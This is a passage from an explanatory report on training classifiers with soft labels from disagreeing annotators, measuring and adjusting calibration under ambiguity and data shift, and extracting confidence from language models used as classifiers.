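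Collecting fifty votes per image takes a lot of work, so in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tried to get the same information from fewer people. To also record uncertainty that a single forced choice leaves out, they asked each person for the most likely label and its probability, optionally the second most likely label and its probability, and any labels that were definitely wrong. For example, someone might answer "truck, 70%" and "car, 20%" and rule out all the animals. The researchers then spread the remaining 10% over the labels that this person had not ruled out.

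They collected such answers from about six people per photograph, instead of 51, for 1,000 photographs, most of them among the most disputed in CIFAR-10H. They then trained networks on 7,000 photographs, varying the labels of only 900. Cross-entropy against held-out human votes (lower is better) was 2.03 with hard labels for those 900, 1.33 with soft labels from 51 people per photograph, and 1.37 with the new soft labels from about six.

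Similar methods work for text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, used tweets about Covid vaccines that one to three people had labelled for the writer's attitude. Soft labels built from the annotators' stated confidence and second choices raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 73.1 to 74.5. On a second dataset, made up of articles debunking Covid disinformation, soft labels from confidence alone raised the score from 69.0 to 71.1. But Wu and colleagues deliberately tested on items with confident labels and little or no disagreement, because those were the only ones where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. Their results therefore show that learning from doubtful examples helps with clear ones, but not how the classifiers behave on ambiguous ones.

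### How closely the models follow human disagreement

The most direct evidence on ambiguous inputs comes from comparing a model's scores with human votes it was not trained on. Singh and colleagues did this on three datasets: ChaosNLI, whose sentence pairs have 100 votes each; POPQUORN, texts that people rated for politeness, with about seven votes each; and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to cover the whole range of disagreement. They left large pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, ten times for each type of label.

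| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Sentence pairs | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on the sentence pairs and made no significant difference on the photographs or the politeness data. They brought the scores closer to the human votes on all three datasets. The paper reports an average fall in KL divergence of 32%, but its own figures are 32% for the photographs, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

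A model can lower its KL divergence from the human votes by being a little less confident about everything, without being especially uncertain about ambiguous inputs. Singh and colleagues therefore also checked whether the entropy of the model's scores was higher where the entropy of the votes was higher. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 with hard labels to 0.28 with soft labels. In the abstract, they report that the correlation was 61% stronger on average across the datasets, and that the models "are uncertain precisely where humans are". That claim is far too strong, because a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in human disagreement from one sentence pair to another.

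As a rough calculation, suppose a developer wants a warning system to flag the most disputed fifth of the sentence pairs and uses the model's entropy to pick them. Random flags would be right 20% of the time. If the model's entropy and the entropy of the human labels follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, about 25% of the flags would be right at a correlation of 0.13, and about 32% at 0.28. So soft labels help, but about two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong.

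The low figure may be partly due to the test data. ChaosNLI uses pairs on which earlier annotators had already split, and correlations tend to be lower when there are few clear cases to contrast with disputed ones. Training the whole network might also work better than training a small classifier on top of a fixed one. On the photographs, which ranged from clear to very unclear, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.49, but this still left about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

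### Softer labels or more accurate ones?

Collecting more votes also corrects mistakes. Suppose a dataset labels a photo "dog", but 45 of 50 new annotators say it is a cat. Training on the new votes will improve the classifier, but most of the benefit may come from changing "dog" to "cat" rather than from recording that five people disagreed. The first experiments on CIFAR-10H compared soft labels with the original hard labels, so they could not separate the two effects.

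Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tried to separate them. They chose 3,045 handwritten digits from MNIST, deliberately including many hard ones, and 2,484 synthetic digits from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues' ambiguous collection. One network had made each synthetic digit by blending two ordinary ones, such as a 4 and a 9, and another had supplied the label probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 people to relabel the images, with about six people labeling each one. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, so one person could accept several digits. In the version of the soft labels that usually worked best, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes".

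They then trained the same networks three times, on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. The majority label and the soft label always favour the same digit. The step from original to majority labels therefore shows what relabelling adds, and the step from majority to soft labels shows what the minority votes add. The researchers also tested separately on images that all annotators had labelled alike and on images that had divided them. These are the results for LeNet, the most capable of their three small networks, with the new human labels as the standard:

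| Test images | Measure | Original labels | New majority labels | New soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, no disagreement | Accuracy | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| | KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Handwritten, disagreement | Accuracy | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| | KL divergence | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, no disagreement | Accuracy | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| | KL divergence | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
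| Synthetic, disagreement | Accuracy | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| | KL divergence | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

On the handwritten digits, relabelling barely changed accuracy, as expected with only about 3% of the majority labels changed. Nearly all of the modest gain came from the minority votes. On the synthetic digits that everyone agreed about, relabelling raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three networks, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. Someone comparing only the first and last columns would have credited soft labels with the whole improvement of 16 to 20 points.

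Soft labels also improved accuracy on unanimously labeled images, where the soft label and the majority label are identical. That gain must come from other training images, from whose split votes the network learned which digits resemble each other. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because fewer than 100 of the synthetic test images were unanimous, so a single image changed accuracy by more than a percentage point. On the handwritten digits, the gains from soft labels were statistically significant only for the two stronger networks and only on disputed images.

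The effect on KL divergence is clearer. When soft labels replaced majority labels, it fell from 1.66 to 0.67 for disputed handwritten digits and stayed at 0.18 for undisputed ones. The network's predictions moved closer to people's votes on the disputed images without becoming less certain on the rest. But much of this improvement also came from relabelling, which accounted for 0.71 of the total fall of 1.13 on the disputed synthetic digits.

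These figures measure agreement with the readers, but a bank needs the digit that the writer meant. MNIST's original labels record that digit, so it can be checked. On the disputed handwritten digits, LeNet matched the intended digit 72.5% of the time after training on the original labels, 69.8% after training on the readers' majority labels and 73.7% after training on soft labels. The lead of soft labels over the original labels is within the variation between runs, but training on soft labels at least did not make LeNet worse at recognizing the intended digit, whereas training on majority labels may have.

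These results come from small grey images of digits and networks small enough to train on a laptop. Pavlovic and colleagues chose this simple setting to keep other factors from interfering, and they warn against assuming similar results for natural photographs, medical images or language. A brief check on the photographs that Collins and colleagues had labelled also found more consistent confidence from one training run to the next, but it did not repeat the separation of the two effects.

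### Softness without human votes

Developers can soften labels without collecting more human judgments. The usual method, label smoothing, takes a small share of the weight from the chosen label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With a share of 10% and three classes, "cat" becomes roughly 93% cat, 3% dog and 3% fox. Every cat photograph gets this same target, whether the cat is clearly visible or half hidden by a hedge, and dog and fox always get equal weight. Another method, mixup, overlays two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportions.

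If training on people's votes helped only by making a network less confident, these methods should work just as well. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared them on CIFAR-10H, training each version ten times.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence from the votes | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 85.7% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
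| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Label smoothing and mixup both brought the scores closer to the votes on average, but made them less useful for identifying which images people disagree on. Human soft labels improved both measures. For a developer who cares only about accuracy, mixup was the best choice, and it needed no extra annotators.

Smoothing can also make errors harder to catch. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's uncertainty could still be used to reject its wrong answers. Smoothing consistently made the uncertainty less useful for this across a range of large tasks and network designs. This happens because training with smoothing holds down the highest raw score more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to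 be wrong, which narrows the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

However, some of the benefit attributed to human votes comes simply from using softer labels. In one comparison, Collins and colleagues replaced the 900 changed labels with uniform ones, which give every class the same probability and so contain no information about the image. Cross-entropy against human votes fell from 2.03 to 1.60, about 60% of the improvement achieved with 51 annotators. The error in the networks' confidence fell from 0.277 to 0.203, the same drop as with the researchers' own soft labels. Most of the 900 photographs were hard ones, so someone first had to identify which images were doubtful. After that, uniform labels were almost as good for the networks' confidence as labels based on people's judgments. Conventional label smoothing even gave better-calibrated confidence than human labels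 when the test used CIFAR-10H, though it matched the votes less well and the ranges of the results overlapped.

Peterson and colleagues tried to isolate the information that votes carry about individual images. For comparison, they averaged the votes within each class, so that every cat photograph got the same soft label, with more weight on dog than on truck. For a network called VGG, cross-entropy against held-out human votes was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.47 with mixup, 0.42 with these class averages and 0.34 with separate soft labels for each image. Class averages therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement over hard labels, and differences between images within a class accounted for the rest. On new photographs with ordinary labels, one of the eight network designs had a lower loss with mixup than with separate soft labels for each image.

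Another network can supply soft labels too, since its scores for an image are already a set of probabilities, but its uncertainty may not match people's. When people relabelled the synthetic digits in the experiment by Pavlovic and colleagues, the favoured digit changed for about 33% of the images. Blending a 4 with a 9 in equal parts doesn't produce an image that half of all readers take for a 4. LeNet reached 88% accuracy on the disputed synthetic images when scored against the machine-made labels it had trained on, but only 56% against human ones. The source of the labels mattered more in this case than whether they were soft, since hard majority labels from people gave a closer match to human votes than soft labels from the machine (a KL divergence of 0.91 compared with 1.61).

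Results from one digit dataset and one way of generating labels don't show how better models would do. Peterson and colleagues found that the averaged scores of eight networks came closer to human votes than any single network trained on hard labels, though not as close as training on the votes did. For text, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work in which the spread of labels from language models partly matched human disagreement and differed between models. A developer using machine-made soft labels therefore needs at least a sample of human votes to check them against.

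### What the extra votes cost

Paying crowd workers is inexpensive. Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 workers $1.50 each, or about $3,900 in total and 39 cents per photograph. But using fewer annotators doesn't necessarily reduce the work. The people who gave probabilities to Collins and colleagues took a median of 32 seconds per photograph, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single click. Six of them therefore needed 192 seconds in total per photograph, while 51 people clicking once needed 92. Asking only for the top label and its probability would have cut the six people's total to an estimated 77 seconds, with slightly worse results. The yes/no/unsure questions about digits took six people roughly 75 seconds per image.

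For crowd work, it makes little difference whether a developer asks a few people for more detail or many people for one click each. The choice matters a lot when annotators are scarce. A hospital may find six radiologists willing to spend half a minute each on a scan, but probably not 51.

Whether six people are enough depends on the goal. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that 50 votes per image are not strictly necessary. In Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI, however, classifiers needed 20 to 50 votes per sentence pair to learn which pairs were ambiguous. The two findings may be compatible, because people who can mark several digits and say "unsure" provide more information than people who must choose one label. When developers have only a few votes per image, they may do slightly better by training the network on one vote at a time than on the average. With five votes per image, Gheibi and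 Ghazizadeh measured a loss of 0.56 when training on single votes and 0.59 when training on the average. These results come from only five training runs, and the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

With a fixed number of votes, collecting more per image also means labeling fewer images. For example, 100,000 votes can cover 100,000 images with one vote each, about 16,700 with six or about 2,000 with 51. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes spreading the votes unevenly, so that some examples get several labels, most get one and others get none. In the related task of drawing boxes around objects, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels did not always help, but that the loss of variety in the images did little harm.

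Most images hardly need extra votes, so it makes sense to collect more on some images than on others. In CIFAR-10H, about 30% of the photographs account for most of the disagreement. A developer could collect three votes on each of 10,000 photographs and 48 more on each of the 3,000 most disputed, for a total of 174,000 votes instead of the 510,000 needed to collect 51 on every photograph. But the first round would miss many of the photographs that most need more votes, because three annotators all agree 37% of the time on an image that would split a larger group 70 to 30.

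### Matching annotators and helping users

Classifiers are still usually tested on their accuracy against a single correct label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* lists alternatives, including cross-entropy, KL divergence and the correlation of entropies, that all compare the model's output with the annotators' votes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that such measures show whether a model matches the human distribution, not whether it leads to good decisions.

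For the photograph of the animal behind the hedge, changing the output from 98% cat to 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox lowers the KL divergence from 0.96 to zero. An animal shelter that only needs to know whether the animal is a pet or wild will act the same way on either output. A vet about to give it a drug that is safe for cats but poisonous to dogs will act differently. The KL divergence falls by the same amount for both, so it doesn't measure how much either of them gains.

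A classifier can match the spread of human labels perfectly and still mislead users. In the earlier skin lesion example, soft-label training on the doctors' votes would push the classifier toward reporting a 40% chance of cancer when the true risk is 10%.

Singh and colleagues argue that a model reporting 60% confidence on an ambiguous case is more valuable than one that falsely reports 100%. That is plausible, and training on soft labels does make the 60% report more likely. But their experiments, like most of the others, measured how far the model's scores were from the annotators' votes, and no experiment gave the scores to a person who had to make a decision.

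## Calibration when people disagree on the right label

Someone who reads "cat, 60%" will probably take it to mean that such labels are right 60% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if this is true. Checking it is simple when each input has one correct label, but when people disagree about the label, researchers first have to decide what counts as right. A classifier can be well calibrated under one definition and badly calibrated under another.

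### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(the label is right, given that the confidence is p) = p

Nobody can check this exactly, because a test set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of 73.2%. Developers therefore group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

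ECE = sum over groups of (group size / all predictions) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 100 predictions in three groups.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 86% | 9 points | 4.5 |

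The expected calibration error is 10%, and this classifier is overconfident in every group. The result depends partly on the grouping, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same wide group cancel out, while narrow groups may hold too few predictions to judge.

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error between 4% and 10%, although networks from a decade earlier were usually well calibrated. Guo and colleagues suspect that calibration got worse partly because networks got larger. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training, a network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

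### Adjusting confidence with a temperature

The standard way to correct a classifier's calibration is temperature scaling. After training, developers divide all the raw scores by the same constant, T, before applying softmax. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly across the labels, while a T below 1 concentrates them on the highest-scoring label. The photograph of the animal behind the hedge had raw scores of 1.70 for cat, 1.25 for dog and 0 for fox.

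| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 (no change) | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 36% | 19% |

The order of the labels never changes, so the classifier still answers "cat" and its accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples they kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method usually did as well as more elaborate ones. It made no improvement on a set of news articles where the ECE was already 0.85%.

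### Why calibration is not enough

Guo and colleagues argue for calibration partly on the grounds that a diagnostic network should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. An objection in ICLR Blogposts is that calibration doesn't make this work, because it concerns averages over many inputs and guarantees nothing about any single input.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, half of them clear and half ambiguous. It gets 95% of the clear ones right and 45% of the ambiguous ones, or 70% overall. Three developers each attach confidence scores to these labels in a different way.

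| Confidence on clear / ambiguous photographs | ECE | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one (ties count half) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 95% / 45% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.148 |
| 99% / 75% | 17% | 0.80 | 0.193 |

The constant 70% is perfectly calibrated, like the uniform 90% in the earlier comparison of three classifiers, but it doesn't show which cases to recheck. The inflated scores still rank the photographs by risk, so anyone who rechecked the lower-scoring half would find 275 of the 300 errors.

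Calibration is useful for predicting average results in advance. If a calibrated classifier has 60% confidence on half of its images and 40% on the other half, its operator can expect 50% accuracy overall before anyone has checked a label. A bank with calibrated default probabilities can also work out which loans would lose money on average and set its cut-off to exclude them, without waiting to see who defaults.

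The Brier score in the last column rewards both calibration and the separation of safe cases from risky ones. It squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a label is right with probability q and the classifier reports p, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so the honest report has the lowest penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If a label is right 70% of the time, the average penalty under that score is 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

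The constant 70% is 25 points too low on the clear photographs and 25 points too high on the ambiguous ones, so the formula adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the penalty in each half. ECE does not detect these errors because they cancel within one group. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is also a proper scoring rule.

### What counts as right

All these measures compare confidence with a reference, which is usually the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that ECE then fails to measure calibration properly when people disagree. They imagine a classifier that always reports the exact share of people who choose each label, and say that it should count as calibrated on ambiguous inputs if any classifier does.

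For every photograph that 60% of people label cat, 30% dog and 10% fox, the imaginary classifier reports "cat, 60%". The majority label is also "cat", so the classifier is right on 100% of these photographs with a confidence of 60%, a gap of 40 points. To bring its ECE to zero, it would have to report 100%, which would hide the disagreement.

Baan and colleagues showed the effect on about 1,500 disputed sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 votes per pair. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, for the task and compared its predicted probabilities with the vote shares before and after temperature scaling.

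| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against majority labels | 14% | 3% | 25% |
| Average distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average difference in entropy from the votes | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Pairs with all three labels in the right order | 62% | 62% | 100% |

The exact vote shares have the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling cuts ECE by more than three-quarters but barely brings the scores closer to the votes, even though the researchers chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test pairs themselves. It reduces the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

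Baan and colleagues would replace ECE with the measures in the lower rows, which compare the output with the votes one input at a time. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the scores and the vote shares. For the hedge photograph, an output of 98% cat, 1% dog and 1% fox is (0.38 + 0.29 + 0.09)/2 = 0.38 away from the votes. But these measures need many votes per input.

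"Breaks down" is a little strong. ECE against majority labels makes sense for predicting how a large panel would vote, since a panel drawn from people who split 60/30/10 will nearly always choose "cat". But for a user who reads "60%" as a measure of doubt about the photograph, it gives the better score to the wrong classifier.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism but keep ECE, changing the labels used to compute it. For each input, they draw one label at random from the annotator distribution and count the classifier as right if its prediction matches. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. A classifier that reports "cat, 60%" for the hedge photograph now matches the drawn label in about 60% of the draws, so this method correctly rates the exact vote shares as well calibrated.

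Tao and colleagues call the drawn label the "true label", which is misleading because a classifier can match the annotators and still be wrong about the facts, as in the skin lesion example. The new measure also shares ECE's old weakness. If the most popular label gets 70% of the votes on average, a classifier that always picks it with 70% confidence gets a perfect result. Tao and colleagues therefore also report proper scores.

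### How majority labels mislead the calibrator

Tao and colleagues used two versions of ECE to show that one can improve while the other gets worse. They generated artificial points in three clusters. Annotators agree completely on the two outer clusters. On the middle one, 70% choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label is always 1. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then tried three standard calibration methods, also fitted to majority labels.

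| Method | ECE against majority labels | ECE against a random annotator |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling (rescales and shifts the scores) | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning (replaces each confidence with the share right in its group) | 1.32% | 9.65% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that all three methods had worked.

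Temperature scaling produced a T of 0.62, which sharpens the output. Suppose the network gives a middle point 90% for label 1 and 10% for label 2, or odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the raw scores by 0.62 raises the odds to the power 1/0.62, which makes them about 35 to 1, or 97% for label 1. The majority label is always label 1, so the gap between the network's confidence and how often it matches the majority shrinks from 10 points to 3. But a random annotator chooses label 1 only 70% of the time, so the gap measured against individual annotators grows from 20 points to 27.

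The majority labels of the middle cluster would not prevent this, because hard labels always push the confidence towards 100%. Only points that the network gets wrong pull T back up. With the vote shares as the target, the cross-entropy for a middle point is lowest at 70% confidence. If the three clusters are equally large, complete confidence in the middle one would make the network overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the data, for an ECE of 10%, which is close to the observed 9.64%.

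Tao and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's confidence in the majority label is higher than the share of annotators who chose it, fitting to majority labels gives a lower T than fitting to the votes. The proof assumes a simplified cluster like the one above, but the networks they tested on real votes behaved the same way. For one network on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 51 votes each, fitting to majority labels gave a T of 2.03, and fitting to the votes gave 3.18.

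### Fitting to the votes instead

The remedy leaves the network alone and changes only the target of the calibration step, unlike soft-label training, which changes the network itself. Tao and colleagues tried several versions, depending on how many votes a developer has:

- With the vote shares, developers can fit T to them directly, or fit a more flexible adjustment called Dirichlet-Soft, which mixes the raw scores of all the labels and has 110 adjustable numbers for ten labels.
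- With individual votes, they can fit T to one randomly chosen vote per input.
- With majority labels only, they can apply label smoothing and set its share to the network's own average doubt, which is 20% if the network gives the majority labels 80% on average.

The researchers tested two networks on each of four datasets. The results below show ECE against a random annotator's label for the first network tested on each dataset.

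| Dataset | No adjustment | T from majority labels | T from vote shares | Dirichlet-Soft | T from softened majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Skin lesions, simulated votes (ISIC 2019) | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Small skin images, simulated votes (DermaMNIST) | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

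Across the eight tests, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Both ends of that range come from the medical images, whose votes were simulated. In the tests with real annotators, the reductions were 71% to 84%.

The simulation limits what the medical results can show. No public set of individual dermatologists' votes existed for the lesion images, so Tao and colleagues drew nine simulated votes per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. Each vote on a melanoma had a 73% chance of being "melanoma" and a 14% chance of being "ordinary mole", whether the lesion looked typical or was hard to diagnose. The experiment can therefore test whether a classifier's confidence drops to about the right level for each condition, but not whether the classifier is less sure about the particular lesions that doctors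 find hard, which is what a warning on ambiguous inputs would need.

In all eight tests in the table, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the error against annotators but didn't lower the networks' confidence enough. In the artificial example, it made the network more confident, because the network was underconfident relative to the majority labels. Real networks usually start out so overconfident that fitting the temperature to majority labels still lowers their confidence, as it should, even though those labels are the wrong target.

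Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found that adjusting a trained classifier's probabilities can bring them much closer to the split in annotators' votes. Five annotators graded each of 9,553 abusive Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1%. Even a perfect model couldn't match five sampled votes exactly, so the researchers estimated the best achievable Brier score and measured how much of the gap to it each step closed. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels closed 50%. A 12-number adjustment fitted to the votes raised this to 67%, and also training the model on the votes raised it to 70%. On two other datasets, one on irony and one on abuse, temperature scaling closed 63% and 27% of the gap respectively, and the extra adjustment added nothing.

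Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, reports that temperatures fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score than temperatures fitted to the votes in all nine set-ups tested. The average difference was only 0.003 on photographs but 0.079 on sentence pairs. Some of this was predictable, because Dogah chose the vote-based temperature to minimise the same Brier score. Dogah also fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set, but the vote-based one on half of the disputed sentence pairs. The vote-based temperature then had a lower ECE even against majority labels in five of the six language set-ups, so part of its advantage probably came from being fitted on disputed pairs rather than from using the votes.

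Fitting to votes can work with only one vote per input. In all eight of Tao and colleagues' tests, one random vote per input gave an ECE within 0.6 points of the result with full vote shares. Bisharat and colleagues also got almost the same Brier score from one vote per comment as from five. The adjustment has so few parameters that thousands of single votes are enough to estimate them. As with soft-label training, discarding the minority votes causes the harm.

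The same simplicity limits what calibration can do about ambiguity, because a temperature applies equally to every input and, in a task with two labels, cannot change which inputs the classifier is least sure about. After ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-10H, confidence was about 2 points away from the annotators' share on nearly unanimous photographs and about 18 points away on the most disputed ones. Dirichlet-Soft cut the ECE of the first CIFAR-10H network by 71%, but its Brier score improved only from 0.112 to 0.109. Setting a separate temperature for each input, using the network's scores and the majority labels, did no better than a single temperature in any of the eight tests.

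Softening every prediction also makes a model perform worse on clear inputs. Bisharat and colleagues' models had their worst Brier scores, 0.32 to 0.34, on comments that all five annotators had graded alike, and their best, 0.06 to 0.07, on those that split three to two. The models rarely gave confident predictions, even where people were certain. Their confidence also did not track how much the annotators disagreed, so a moderator using such a model would see believable percentages but still not know which comments were contentious.

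### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to choose T resemble the data the classifier will work on. This assumption often fails in deployment, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that classifiers of blood-cell images were well calibrated on the scanner they were trained on but poorly calibrated on others. On the original scanner the ECE was 0.4%, so temperature scaling had nothing to correct and gave a T of about 1. On new scanners the ECE was 34.8% without scaling and 31.5% with that T. Fitting the temperature to labelled images from the new scanner reduced the ECE to 7.0%, and 16 to 32 such images were enough for most of the improvement.

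A temperature fitted on old data can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one collection and applied them to another. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of model and disease, but ECE rose in some cases and fell in others, so someone monitoring only ECE could have missed the problem. The temperatures were below 1, as in the example with three clusters, so they raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

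Some precautions can improve calibration on changed data before any new labels arrive. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as different scanners, places and patient groups. Averaging three networks improved calibration on the changed data, and so did starting from a large pretrained network. For single networks, the best step was to add some unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, when fitting the calibrator. However, this often made calibration worse on the original kind of data. The texture pictures probably lower confidence on all inputs, which helps when accuracy has dropped but makes the classifier underconfident when it hasn't.

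Fresh labels are a more reliable remedy, but they may arrive late. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found that models predicting loan defaults had an ECE of 7% to 8% in a later period. Recalibration cut this to between 0.5% and 2.9%, but it used outcomes from that same period, which a lender would not yet have. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule isn't always safe either. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when the model was poorly calibrated and sometimes did harm when it wasn't.

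These studies score each prediction against a single label or outcome, so they don't cover what happens when ambiguous inputs stay the same but the people judging them change. A comment that splits readers 70 to 30 in one country may split them 40 to 60 in another, and a classifier calibrated to the first group's votes would be wrong for the second. Fitting a new temperature might need little data, since about 250 photographs were enough for Tao and colleagues on CIFAR-10H. But a new temperature couldn't correct the prediction for this comment, because it can't change which label the classifier ranks first.

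## Language models used as classifiers

Developers trained most of the classifiers discussed so far for a single task. Many developers now skip this training and use a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, instead. They write a prompt that defines the categories, gives rules for doubtful cases and contains the text to label, and the model returns a label. With a different prompt, the same model can moderate posts, grade exam answers or detect the emotion in a message.

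A language model produces text, not one score per category, so the developer has to decide where to look for its uncertainty.

### Three ways to read the uncertainty

Suppose a moderator asks a language model whether the comment "You're being ridiculous" is toxic, and wants a yes or a no.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the start of the answer, it might give "yes" 63%, "no" 27% and other openings, such as "It", the remaining 10%. The developer can ignore the other openings and rescale, which gives "yes" 70%. This token probability is the closest equivalent to a softmax score.

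The developer can also prompt the model for a confidence level, and it might output "95%". The model generates that number like any other text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match the 70%.

A third option is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the software draws each answer from the token probabilities, about seven in ten will be "yes". Developers can lower the temperature, which works like the divisor in temperature scaling. At a temperature of 0.5, about 84% of answers will be "yes", and at 0 nearly all will.

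The token probability and the count can indicate different levels of uncertainty when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model may write in one run that the comment attacks a person, after which "yes" is 99% likely, and in another that it attacks an argument, after which "no" is 99% likely. The uncertainty then appears only in the count, because the token probability is high in each run.

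| Where the developer looks | Possible result for "You're being ridiculous" |
|---|---|
| Token probability, direct answer | 70% yes |
| Stated confidence | 95% yes |
| Ten direct answers, temperature 1 | About 7 yes, 3 no |
| Ten direct answers, temperature 0 | 10 yes |
| Ten answers after written reasoning | Perhaps 6 yes, 4 no, each with a token probability near 99% |

The provider may limit which confidence estimates a classifier can use. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't return token probabilities. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) obtained them for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, so availability seems to vary by model.

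Another drawback of stated confidence is that models use very few numbers. When labelling film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its labels would give 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% would mean rejecting 39.7%, because there is no cut-off in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer values by averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. With these values, reaching 98% required rejecting only 28.1% of labels, but the method needs token probabilities, which some services don't provide.

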